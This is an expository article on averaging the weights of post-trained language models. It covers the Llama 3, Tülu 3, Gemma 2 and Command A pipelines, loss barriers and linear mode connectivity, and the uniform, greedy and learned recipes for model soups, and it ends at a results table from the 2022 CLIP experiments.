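# Averaging Post-Trained Language Models Across Hyperparameter and Data Variants

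## Post-training runs and the pipelines that average them

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Weight averaging merges several trained models of the same architecture into one by taking the mean of each weight. Several developers of language models use the technique in post-training, the last phase of development. By that time they have usually trained the same model more than once, with different settings or on different selections of data. Without averaging, they would keep the best version and discard the others. Researchers often call the averaged model a "model soup", and the models that go into it are its ingredients.

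Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, and it uses a small share of the data. For example, the Korean company SK Telecom trained its model A.X K2 on about 8.5 trillion tokens, some 8.2 trillion of them in pre-training, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

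### How Llama 3 became an assistant

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a large post-training effort at Meta in detail. The biggest model in the family has 405 billion parameters, or weights. Meta's team trained a reward model, used it to filter the language model's own answers, and fine-tuned the language model in two ways. They went through this sequence six times.

A reward model is a network that scores answers. To train it, Meta asked annotators to converse with its current models. For each prompt the annotators saw two answers from two different models, chose the better one and graded the difference on a four-step scale; sometimes they also edited the winner to improve it further. The team dropped pairs without a clear winner and trained on the rest. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for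 AI, write down the standard objective. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training maximises

log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. That value is the model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers y⁺, so training pushes the two scores apart in the direction the annotators chose.

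Rejection sampling uses the reward model to make training data, without changing any weights. For each prompt collected during annotation, the best chat model so far generates 10 to 30 answers, the reward model scores them, and the team keeps the highest-scoring one.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights by training the pre-trained model to reproduce the winning answers, along with synthetic examples for particular skills and a little human-curated data. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, includes only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. Meta trained its largest models this way for 8,500 to 9,000 steps.

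Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the SFT model and returns to pairs of answers. Write p(y) for the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer y, and p₀(y) for the probability under the model it started from. In the form that Lambert and colleagues give, DPO maximises

log σ( β · log( p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺) ) − β · log( p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻) ) )

This has the same form as the reward model's objective, but it uses the change in an answer's probability since training began in place of the score. This step doesn't require running a separate reward model. The constant β, which Meta set to 0.1, controls how strongly the objective keeps the model close to its starting point. Meta also tried PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found that DPO needed less computation at this scale and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

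After DPO, the next round begins. Annotators compare answers from the new models, which also generate new synthetic data. Meta describes SFT as starting from the pre-trained model, so only the comparisons and synthetic examples carry over from one round to the next.

Other pipelines use more reinforcement learning, in which the language model (called the policy in this setting) writes answers, receives a reward for each and is updated to favour those that earned more. Lambert and colleagues added a stage after DPO in which the model earns reward only when a check confirms that its answer is correct, which is possible in arithmetic, for example. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, SK Telecom follows SFT with several stages of reinforcement learning that train instruction following, human preferences, tool use and safety together. The stages in these pipelines differ from Meta's, but each still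 starts from the previous stage's weights.

### Why a stage produces more than one model

Teams usually train several models at each stage of such a pipeline, although a diagram of it shows only one leaving each stage. A run is one complete training of a model at one stage, with fixed hyperparameters, random seed and data. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at some point during a run.

Hyperparameters are settings that the model does not learn during training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or the number of passes over the data. Developers mostly choose them by trial and error, and each combination they try produces a finished model. Lambert and colleagues settled on a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their 8-billion-parameter SFT model after comparing learning rates, ways of computing the loss and numbers of passes.

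The random seed is the number that initializes the random-number generator, and it determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights and sometimes noticeably different scores.

Data probably accounts for even more of the surplus. A data version is a selection, filtering or mixture of the training examples for a stage, and Meta's team adjusted its mixture in every round. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how the team had earlier Llama 3 models grade coding examples for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with full marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the strict filter had removed many of the harder problems. The team then revised the answers to the hardest ones until they passed. It needed models trained on the different versions of the data to notice the drop and confirm the fix.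 Lambert and colleagues list thirteen mixtures of preference data that they tried, with average scores between 60.84 and 62.27.

These runs use enough compute that discarding the resulting models is wasteful. The final SFT run took 192 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model (32 graphics processors, or GPUs, for six hours) and 3,200 GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model (64 GPUs for fifty hours). Surplus models can be averaged, but they also have other uses. Meta had annotators compare models trained on different data mixtures, and sometimes used the best checkpoint for one skill to generate examples of that skill.

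### Taking the mean of the weights

Let θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_K stand for the weights of K models with the same architecture, each written out as one long list of numbers. Weight averaging forms

θ̄ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K) / K

position by position. Suppose three runs of a toy network with only three weights end at (0.2, −1.0, 3.0), (0.4, −0.7, 2.4) and (0.3, −0.7, 3.0). The averaged model has the weights (0.3, −0.8, 2.8). A developer who trusts the first run more can give it a share of one half and the others a quarter each, which yields (0.275, −0.85, 2.85). The shares must add up to 1, so raising one ingredient lowers the others. Cohere, which builds models for businesses, points out a convenient property in *Command A* (2025), its report on a model with 111 billion parameters: an average of averages is itself a weighted average of the original ingredients. If nobody trains the model further between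 two averaging steps, the two collapse into one.

The averaged model is a new network, and its output generally differs from the average of its ingredients' outputs. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another triples the input whether the weights are 1 and 3 or 3 and 1. Averaging the outputs of these two networks also gives three times the input, but averaging their weights gives a network with weights 2 and 2, which quadruples it. The arithmetic alone therefore does not guarantee that an averaged model behaves like its ingredients.

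An older technique, the prediction ensemble, averages the models' outputs rather than their weights. For a language model, this means running every ingredient on the text so far, averaging the probabilities they assign to each possible next token, choosing a token, and repeating. An ensemble of five models needs about five times the memory and computation of a single model for every answer. Cohere serves its model on two high-end GPUs; an ensemble of three such models would need six. Keeping specialised models separate and sending each question to the right one saves the computation but not the memory. An averaged model needs the same memory and computation as any one ingredient, however many ingredients it has.

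Ensembles remain practical when they only need to run once over a fixed dataset, because customers don't have to wait for their output. Cohere's *Command A* describes using an ensemble of reward models in this way to relabel about four million lower-quality preference examples.

Developers average models that differ from one another to varying degrees. Checkpoints from a single run are the most similar, since they share hyperparameters, seed and data and differ only in how long they were trained. Separate runs on the same data differ more, through their seeds or hyperparameters. Runs on different versions of the data train models for the same purpose, but on partly different examples. Specialists differ the most because they were trained for different skills, such as programming or refusing dangerous requests. Developers average similar models mostly to cancel out chance effects of training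 and average specialists to combine their skills, so a good result in one of these settings is weak evidence that averaging will work in another.

### Checkpoints of a single run

Averaging along a run is the oldest of these practices. Statisticians worked it out around 1990, and it is often called Polyak averaging. Training estimates the direction of each step from a small random batch of examples, so each step is noisy, and towards the end of a run the weights tend to jitter around a good position without settling on it. If one weight is 1.3, 0.8 and 0.9 at three successive checkpoints, the mean of 1.0 may be closer to the centre of the jitter than any of the three values.

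Two variants are common in neural networks. Stochastic weight averaging, which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the learning rate constant or lets it rise and fall in cycles, so that the weights go on exploring, and takes a plain mean of checkpoints from that period. An exponential moving average updates a second copy of the weights after every step t by the rule

m_t = α · m_{t−1} + (1 − α) · θ_t

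with α slightly below 1. Recent weights count most, and older ones fade. With α at 0.999, the copy reflects roughly the last thousand steps.

Meta also averaged checkpoints before post-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The team lowered the learning rate to zero during the last stretch of pre-training, then averaged checkpoints from that stretch to produce the final base model, from which it trained the Llama 3 assistants.

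Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, applied the practice to preference training. They aligned an 11-billion-parameter model specialised in Polish using DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO that adds a penalty whenever the probability of the preferred answer falls below its starting value. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, then averaged three models from different phases of that one run in equal shares. Because the learning rate never fell, the model had no chance to settle, and any benefit from averaging may simply be what lowering the learning rate would have provided.

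Checkpoints from a single run require no extra training, because teams already save them in case a machine fails. But they complement each other least when averaged. If the run has a badly chosen learning rate or a flaw in its data, every checkpoint has the same problem, and averaging doesn't remove it.

### What developers disclose

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta averages models from experiments with "various versions of data or hyperparameters" at each reward-model, SFT or DPO stage. The one-sentence disclosure omits the number of models and the weight given to each, and includes no comparison with the best single run. It is notable for its scope, since it covers differences in data as well as hyperparameters and includes reward models, which score text rather than generate it.

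*Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team's report on Google DeepMind's open models with 2.6, 9 and 27 billion parameters, is almost as brief. The team applied SFT and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model trained on people's comparisons. To improve overall performance, it averaged "the models obtained after each phase", which a later paragraph describes as models from runs with different hyperparameters. The first description could mean averaging the SFT model with the RLHF model, while the second suggests averaging several runs of the same phase, and the team may well have done both.

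The same report includes ablations, experiments that change one component at a time to measure what it contributes. The Gemma Team tested the depth of the network, two designs of its attention layers, the span of text that some layers attend to, and the format of the prompts. Its main test was of distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to each token. A 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 67.7 on average over three benchmarks with distillation, and 60.3 without it. The ablations did not test averaging. Distillation could in principle do a similar job to averaging, since a student can learn from several teachers, though it takes another training run. The team used both methods in post-training, teaching its models with a larger teacher and also averaging runs.

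Ociepa and colleagues compared the plain mean with TIES, which trims small differences between models and resolves disagreements over sign before averaging, and Model Stock, which derives the mixing proportions from the geometry of the models' weights. On a set of Polish benchmarks, they found that the plain mean with equal shares "consistently yielded the most favorable results". They give no scores for this comparison, so readers cannot tell how large the margin was or how much any method gained over the best checkpoint. They also tried adding the original base model as a fourth model in the average, but don't report the result, and averaged different SFT runs before alignment.

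*Command A* describes how Cohere organises most of post-training around averaging. Cohere's engineers first fine-tuned a general instruction-following model, then trained six specialists from it for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual tasks, long documents, and answering from retrieved sources. They averaged these six and trained six new specialists from the result, using reinforcement learning and preference methods. They then averaged the new specialists and trained that second average further to improve its style. They chose each specialist's weight in the average partly by rule of thumb, raising it when the average was weak in that specialist's area, and partly by brute-force search. More complicated formulas did not significantly improve on the weighted mean.

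Cohere also used smaller averages within this scheme. For the code specialist, it ran the first SFT stage with several seeds and averaged the best two or three models to reduce the variation between runs and in their scores on small test sets. It averaged across seeds again after a second stage on better data. Cohere's engineers call the averaged model "a strictly superior initialisation" for further training, but give no scores with that claim. They also averaged specialists with the model they started from. Much of the specialist training used short texts, which damaged the ability to handle long ones, and this averaging recovered a significant part of that ability while keeping the new skill.

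The averaged model scored 1.8% lower on average than the best specialist. The great majority of metrics stayed within 2.5% of the specialist's level, with the largest losses in code. A short further round of SFT, with a learning rate ten to twenty times lower than before, brought many metrics back to the specialists' level or above. These figures compare the averaged model with six separate specialists, which no customer could conveniently use at once. They do not show whether it beats a single model trained on all the data together, the alternative most developers would consider.

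The clearest published test of averaging across seeds is by Lambert and colleagues, who repeated the SFT stage of Tülu 3 with different seeds and the same data. They tried averages of the resulting models and reported the best one at each size, but decided against averaging.

| Model size | Single runs, average score by seed | Best averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 59.9 (seed 42), 60.1 (123), 59.8 (456), 59.8 (789), 59.8 (1011) | 60.2 (seeds 42 and 123) |
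| 70 billion parameters | 71.8 (seed 42), 70.0 (123), 72.6 (456) | 72.5 (seeds 123 and 456) |

At the smaller size, there was hardly any variation for averaging to remove, and the gain over the best run was 0.1 points. At the larger size, the best averaged model combined the worst run, which scored 70.0, with the best, which scored 72.6. The averaged model scored 72.5, well above their mean of 71.3 but slightly below the best run. The team concluded that the best average was comparable to the best seed, and kept the best single run at both sizes.

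At the larger size, the average scored 0.7 higher than the 71.8 from the default seed, but a developer who had trained three times and tested all three runs would gain nothing from averaging. The team also picked both the best run and the best average after seeing their scores, which somewhat inflates both results. The Tülu 3 runs differed only in their seeds, so the experiment doesn't test Meta's practice of including runs trained on different versions of the data. Such runs can each add more to an average, but they also differ more from one another.

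### What averaging saves and what it costs

Most of the stated reasons for averaging are practical. The most immediate is that the models often exist already. After a search over learning rates, a team can average the resulting models without further training, in one pass through the saved files. This argument holds for searches and comparisons of data versions that the team needed anyway, but it is weaker when someone trains extra seeds solely to average them. For a model the size of the larger Tülu 3, each additional SFT run would take about 3,200 GPU-hours, and the published result suggests a modest gain.

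Protection against an unlucky run is a better reason to average than the table might suggest. The three large Tülu 3 runs differed only in their seed, yet their scores spanned 2.6 points. A team can avoid a bad run by selecting the best one, but selection relies on test scores, which are also partly luck, especially on small test sets. *Command A* argues that averaging the final checkpoints of equivalent runs can reduce overfitting and make the model more robust. This is plausible, but the paper offers it as a general rationale, without an experiment to isolate the effect.

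Cohere averaged specialist models so that separate teams could work on different skills at the same time, each with its own data, settings and training method. Programming data is easy to produce in bulk because a computer can check it, whereas safety data depends more on human annotators, and a single training run would have had to balance the two from the start. By averaging the specialists at the end, Cohere could adjust the balance between skills without retraining. At this scale, even large changes to a specialist's weight in the average changed the scores in its field by only two or three per cent.

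Cohere had to plan its six specialist models for averaging from the beginning. All of them started from the same instruction-following model. Each also trained on a small amount of data from the other fields, because specialists could otherwise damage one another's skills once averaged. The engineers traced some of this damage to small inconsistencies in style or formatting, and they came to regard consistency between the specialists as more important than any one model's peak performance.

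The averaged model also needed further training. In blind comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, human judges preferred an early averaged model in 43.2% of general tasks and 30.0% of coding tasks, counting ties as half a win. After the final training phase, the figures were 50.4% and 46.8%. These results don't show how much of the initial shortfall came from averaging and how much came from training the specialists with little attention to style.

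Computing a new average takes almost no time, but testing it takes longer. Cohere's engineers tracked about 500 metrics, and they had to run each new average on all the test questions to know whether it was an improvement. They also built averages that left out one specialist to find out which specialist was harming the others. With six specialists and a single choice of shares, that already makes seven models to test, the full average and six that each leave out one specialist.

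## Why separately fine-tuned models can be averaged

Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a useless network, because many different arrangements of weights produce the same behaviour. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the rectifier, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network with one input x, two rectifier units and one output, with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), computes |x|, the size of x without its sign. If x is 3, the units output 3 and 0; if x is −3, they output 0 and 3, so the network outputs 3 in both cases.

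Swapping the two units changes the input weights to (−1, 1) and leaves the output weights at (1, 1), and the network still computes |x|. The average of the original and swapped networks has input weights (0, 0), so it outputs zero for every x.

A layer with n units has n! possible orders, or 3,628,800 for ten units. When training starts from random weights, the order a network ends up with is largely a matter of chance. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also allow other rearrangements that leave the output unchanged.

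### The loss barrier

To find out whether two models can be averaged, researchers test the networks that lie between them. Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of the two models, and L the loss on a fixed set of examples. The straight line between them consists of the networks

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_A + λ · θ_B

for λ from 0 to 1, with the equal average at λ = ½. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss above the straight-line interpolation of the two models' own losses:

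B = max over λ of [ L(θ(λ)) − (1 − λ) · L(θ_A) − λ · L(θ_B) ]

Some papers, including *BUMP* (2026), subtract the plain mean of the two losses instead. The two versions are equal when the models have the same loss.

In the example with the swapped units, the network at position λ computes |1 − 2λ| · |x|. Suppose the test inputs are 1 and −1 and the loss is squared error. The loss is zero at both ends, 0.25 a quarter of the way along and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1.

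Two models are linearly mode connected when the loss barrier on the straight line between their weights is close to zero. Their equal average then has a loss little or no higher than the mean of their losses, though it may be worse than the better model. By 2018 researchers had shown that curved paths of low loss connect most pairs of trained networks, but this doesn't show that those networks can be averaged, because the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

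### Sharing the start of training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when the barrier disappears. They made two copies of an image classifier with random weights and trained both with the same settings, but gave each copy the images in a different random order and with different random distortions. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the trained copies, over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders. They counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than two percentage points.

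Only the smallest network, a handwritten-digit recogniser with 266,000 weights, passed this test. For the larger networks, interpolating between the two copies' weights raised the error to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights.

The team then trained a single network partway before copying it. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, 2,000 shared steps out of 63,000 (3% of training) were enough to make the finished copies linearly connected. VGG-16, a larger one, needed 1.5%. Two networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, needed 16% and 20%. The barriers were the same when the team gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run from every branching point, so the result for these two networks wasn't due to later copies having less time to drift apart.

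Fine-tuning takes this much further, because the runs share all of pre-training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on 50,000 images from each of four collections. They compared the results with networks trained on the same images from random weights. Pairs of fine-tuned models generally had no barrier between them, and some points on the line scored slightly better than either model. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, which were only slightly smaller when both models started from the same random weights.

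The team also measured how far apart the models in each pair were, as the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights:

| Images | Two fine-tuned models | Two models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Quick sketches | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

Fine-tuned models ended up much closer together than models trained from scratch on three of the four collections. On the X-rays the difference in distance was small, yet the pair trained from scratch still had a barrier, so distance can't be the whole explanation. Neyshabur and colleagues also interpolated between models fine-tuned on different collections, such as sketches and photographs, and again found a gain in the middle of the line.

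### What the shared start does

Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to keep their units in the same order. By the end of pre-training, each unit responds to particular patterns in its input, and fine-tuning mostly adjusts these responses without reassigning them to other units. The seventeenth unit of a layer therefore has much the same function in every run, so averaging combines weights with similar functions. Starting from identical random weights is less reliable, because the units don't yet have stable functions and a different order of examples can push them towards different ones. This would explain why the copies that Frankle and colleagues made at the very beginning of training did not average well.

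*Git Re-Basin* (2022) supports this account. Its algorithms reorder the units of one network to match those of another. This reordering connected large, independently trained ResNets without any barrier, but it failed for thin networks, which have few units per layer, so the order of the units probably isn't the only obstacle.

The shared start also keeps the weight changes small. If θ₀ stands for the pre-trained weights and δ_A and δ_B for the changes that two runs make to them, the averaged model is

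θ₀ + (δ_A + δ_B) / 2

so averaging leaves the pre-trained weights alone and affects only the changes. A standard result from calculus shows why small changes are safer. Suppose the loss never bends by more than M along the line (M is a limit on its second derivative) and the models are a distance d apart. Then

B ≤ M · d² / 8

and halving the distance cuts the highest possible barrier to a quarter. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise explains the importance of a shared checkpoint by a bound that tightens as the models get closer. In the clip-art experiment, the models trained from scratch were 4.6 times further apart than the fine-tuned ones, so with equal curvature their limit would be about 21 times higher. M is hard to determine for a real network, which makes the formula more useful as an explanation than as a forecast.

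### Evidence from large language models

The measurements so far come from image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives reasons to expect linear connectivity in large language models too: their fine-tuned versions share a very long training history, and they have so many weights that low-loss solutions should be plentiful. The paper adds that neither reason guarantees that arbitrary checkpoints can be merged safely.

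In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) measured barriers directly. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 3.5 (0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters) into specialists for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each layer's original weights and adds to them the product of two small trained matrices. The average barrier between specialists grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35, even after five times as many steps as the specialists needed to reach their best validation loss.

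Kozodoi and colleagues call this 0.35 rise in loss moderate. If they measured loss in the usual way, as the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, the geometric mean of that probability falls by about 30%. This is a noticeable deterioration, but much smaller than when interpolating between image classifiers trained from scratch, which produces models that do no better than guessing.

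Published averages provide indirect evidence that large barriers do not separate larger fine-tuned models. The best average of two seeds of the larger Tülu 3 model scored above the mean of the two models' scores, so benchmark scores did not dip at that midpoint. Cohere's averages of six specialist models came within a few per cent of the specialists' scores, which could not have happened if large barriers had separated the specialists.

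*Will it Merge?* (2026) found that what a model learns from a training example is more likely to survive merging if the base model already had some knowledge of it. The pattern held for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. This fits the account above, since learning partly known material should need only a small weight change.

### Learning rates

Models trained at a higher learning rate can gain more from averaging, even though a higher rate moves the weights further at each step. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (Zhang, Theus and colleagues, 2025) merged pairs of image classifiers trained at the same rate and compared the accuracy of each merged model with that of the single models. On a benchmark with 100 kinds of object, the median gain was 1.2 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.2 but only 0.2 points at a rate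 of 0.01, although the single models reached about 75% accuracy in both cases. Merging failed at rates above a certain point.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the amount of randomness in training, which they approximate as

S = η / ( B · (1 − μ) )

Here η is the learning rate, B the number of examples in each batch (not the barrier), and μ the momentum, the share of the previous step that carries over into the next. As S increases, the gain from merging rises and then falls. Raising the learning rate reduced the gain with batches of 16 examples but increased it with batches of 128 or 256. Whether a learning rate is too high for averaging therefore depends on the batch size.

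The team found a similar benefit from larger learning rates in a two-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, where the two models to be merged branched off from one run and trained for another 20,000 steps. *CABS+* (2026) also reports a peak for fine-tuned language models. The merged model scored best, at 81.30%, when the models being merged were trained at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and its score fell at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The paper attributes this to higher rates sending models for different tasks in different directions, which at first reduces conflicts between them but eventually also removes what they have in common.

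Averaging models from a hyperparameter search is also harder because the models were trained with different learning rates, and therefore with different amounts of noise. When Zhang and colleagues merged models for different tasks, those trained with moderately more noise merged best with one another but became less compatible with models trained at other noise levels.

### Longer fine-tuning

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, tested whether better-trained specialists make better averages. They fine-tuned an image model separately on each of eight tasks, and T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on each of seven, for between 2 and 2,048 steps. They then merged one specialist per task, all trained for the same number of steps. Their merging methods included the plain mean and task arithmetic, which adds up the weight changes, multiplies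 the sum by a tuned factor and adds the result to the base model.

| Ingredients | Method | Best accuracy (training steps) | Accuracy after 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image models, full fine-tuning | Plain mean | 65.9% (2,048) | 65.9% |
| Image models, full fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | 72.7% (256) | 69.8% |
| Image models, LoRA | Plain mean | 65.4% (128) | 60.3% |
| Image models, LoRA | Task arithmetic | 67.0% (128) | 61.1% |
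| T5, full fine-tuning | Plain mean | 65.2% (1,024) | 65.0% |
| T5, full fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | 73.7% (256) | 70.1% |

Long training hurt task arithmetic throughout, even though the specialists kept improving. The average accuracy of the fully fine-tuned T5 models on their own tasks rose from 78.2% at 256 steps to 81.9% at 2,048. Long training also hurt the plain mean, except under full fine-tuning, and the plain mean scored lower than task arithmetic in every row.

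Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to difficult examples. In the image tasks, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the total loss after the first 100 steps, so the rest of the training was mostly spent fitting them. To measure memorisation, the team trained 40 models per task, leaving some examples out of each, and compared confidence on each example between models that had trained on it and models that hadn't. The difference grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048 for hard examples, but never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones. Memorising an unusual example takes weight changes that are useful for nothing else, and these conflict with the changes in other specialist models. Over half of the examples that the merged models forgot came from the hardest 30%. However, removing the hard examples from training produced worse merges, and stopping training early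 worked better.

Kozodoi and colleagues found an even stronger effect on the plain mean of their Qwen specialists. The mean did best when the specialists had completed only a quarter to three quarters of their optimal training, and lost 14 to 23 percentage points when they had trained for five times the optimum. TIES, the trimming method that Ociepa and colleagues also tried, improved with training past the optimum, whereas Horoi and colleagues had seen it deteriorate. Kozodoi and colleagues cite their larger adapters and models as a likely reason for the difference.

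These losses occurred even though the barrier between pairs of specialists was moderate. This may be partly because the barrier is measured between two models, while the average combined five and included only a fifth of each one's weight change. The role of LoRA is also unclear. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that it keeps models from moving too far from the base model, but in experiments by Horoi and colleagues, averaging harmed LoRA models more than fully fine-tuned ones. The LoRA models were trained with learning rates five to ten times higher, which could explain some of the damage.

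Both studies merged models fine-tuned for different tasks. Models that differ only in their hyperparameters train on the same hard examples, so they should conflict less, but neither study tested this.

### Text classifiers in separate basins

Starting from the same pre-trained model is sometimes not enough for averaging to work. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, all fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions differed only in their random seed, which also set the initial weights of a new output layer. The models fell into two clusters, with low barriers between models in the same cluster and high barriers between models in different clusters. Each cluster lies in its own region of connected low loss, which researchers call a basin.

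The clusters had nearly equal mean accuracy on ordinary test examples, 84.4% and 83.9%. Juneja and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to catch models that only compare words. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", even though the two sentences share all their important words. On such pairs, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% accuracy and the smaller cluster of 12 models averaged 9.6%. Apparently, models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while those in the larger cluster had learned some grammar.

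Models also formed clusters in two other tasks, though with weaker contrasts. Among 100 models that identified duplicate questions, the clusters had similar scores on a diagnostic set, 0.436 and 0.424. Among 48 models that judged whether sentences were grammatical, one model stood apart from the rest and did best on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. Further training did not generally merge the clusters. Models near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger cluster, but those at the centre of either cluster moved deeper into it.

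Juneja and colleagues found a barrier between their models because the models had learned to solve the task differently. Swapped units do not seem to be the cause. The shared start had fixed the order of the units, and when they applied the *Git Re-Basin* approach, the best match it found left every unit in its place.

The new output layer probably contributed to these barriers and clusters. Its random initial weights cause arbitrary updates to the rest of the network during the first training steps, and these updates differ from seed to seed. When the team trained the output layer alone before training the whole network, the barriers became much smaller and the clusters largely disappeared. Language models avoid this problem during supervised fine-tuning because they keep their pre-trained output layer. Reward models usually get a new output layer, so measurements on text-generating models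 may not apply to reward models.

Better pre-training may also help. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer, showed no clear clusters in the same experiment. This single comparison is encouraging for current language models, which were trained on far more text than either.

Models fine-tuned from different base models don't even have their units in the same order. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically requires either a common early phase of training or a rearrangement of one model's units. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) goes beyond reordering and aligns independently pre-trained transformers by learning more general transformations of their weights. A plain average of two assistants from different base models is therefore likely to fail,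 even if their architectures are identical.

### Checking the line before averaging

None of these conditions reliably predicts whether two particular models will average well, but a developer can test it directly. Juneja and colleagues evaluated each pair of models at every tenth of the line between them, using 512 random examples, and found the same clusters with only 256. Measuring a language model's loss on a few hundred held-out answers takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate text.

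Five candidate models form ten pairs, so testing nine intermediate points per pair takes 90 evaluations. A developer who only wants equal averages can begin with the ten midpoints, since the other points are unequal averages. Benchmark accuracy is worth checking as well as loss, because Juneja and colleagues found that low loss between two models did not always come with higher accuracy.

The tolerance should depend on how much ordinary runs vary. The two-point margin that Frankle and colleagues used for image classifiers would be too wide for the smaller Tülu 3 model, whose five seeds scored within 0.3 points of each other. A flat line also doesn't prove that the models are good, since the BERT models that ignored word order were well connected to each other.

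With three or more ingredients, testing pairs is not enough, because the loss can be low along every edge of a triangle and still rise in the middle. Juneja and colleagues saw small rises of this kind even among models from the same cluster. The developer therefore has to evaluate the full average too. Greedy selection, which Kozodoi and colleagues included in their comparison, does this at each step. It adds a model only if the average's held-out score improves, so it leaves out any model separated from the current average by a loss barrier.

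## Choosing which runs to average and how to weight them

After a hyperparameter search, a developer has to decide which runs to average and how much weight to give each. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared three recipes for making these choices, using image classifiers and small text classifiers. Later papers on language models still use these recipes as baselines.

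### Three recipes

The uniform recipe averages all runs with equal weight. It needs no test scores, but one badly trained run can spoil the result.

The greedy recipe uses a validation set, a set of examples kept out of training, to decide which runs to include:

1. Score every model on the validation set and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start with the best model.
3. Take the next model on the list, average it in equal shares with all the models kept so far, and score the result.
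4. Keep the new model if the score is at least as high as before. Otherwise drop it for good.
5. Go back to step 3 until the list runs out.

Suppose models A, B and C score 74.0%, 73.2% and 71.5%. The greedy recipe starts with A, the best model. The average of A and B scores 74.9%, so the recipe keeps B. Adding C lowers the score to 74.6%, so the recipe drops C and returns the average of A and B. It never tests the average of A and C, which might have scored higher. Testing every combination would take seven evaluations for three models and more than 10²¹ for 72 models. The greedy recipe needs at most 143 evaluations for 72 models, one for each model and one for each attempted addition.

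The greedy average can't score below the best single model on the validation set, because it starts with that model and rejects every addition that lowers the score. It may still score lower on other data. If the validation set has 1,000 questions, the average of A and B answered nine more correctly than A did, and some of that difference may be luck. A could score higher than the average on 1,000 new questions, and validation scores may not predict performance well on questions of a different kind.

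The learned recipe treats the shares themselves as something to train. With α₁, …, α_K for the shares, f for the network's raw outputs and ℓ for the loss, it minimises

Σ_j ℓ( β · f( x_j ; α₁θ₁ + … + α_Kθ_K ), y_j )

over the validation examples x_j with correct answers y_j. The extra number β rescales the outputs and so adjusts how confident the model is. Wortsman and colleagues kept the shares positive and made them add up to 1. The recipe has to hold all the models in memory at once, which rules it out for many large networks. In a second version, every layer of the network gets its own set of shares.

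### The 2022 experiments

The main experiment used CLIP, an image model that OpenAI pre-trained to match pictures with captions. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings, including the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the strength of augmentation, which alters the training images at random. They held back 2% of the training images, roughly 25,000, for validation. To measure performance under distribution shift, they averaged the accuracy on five other collections, including sketches, artistic renditions and a newly gathered set of photographs.

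| Method | ImageNet | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Uniform average | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy average | 81.03% | 50.75% |
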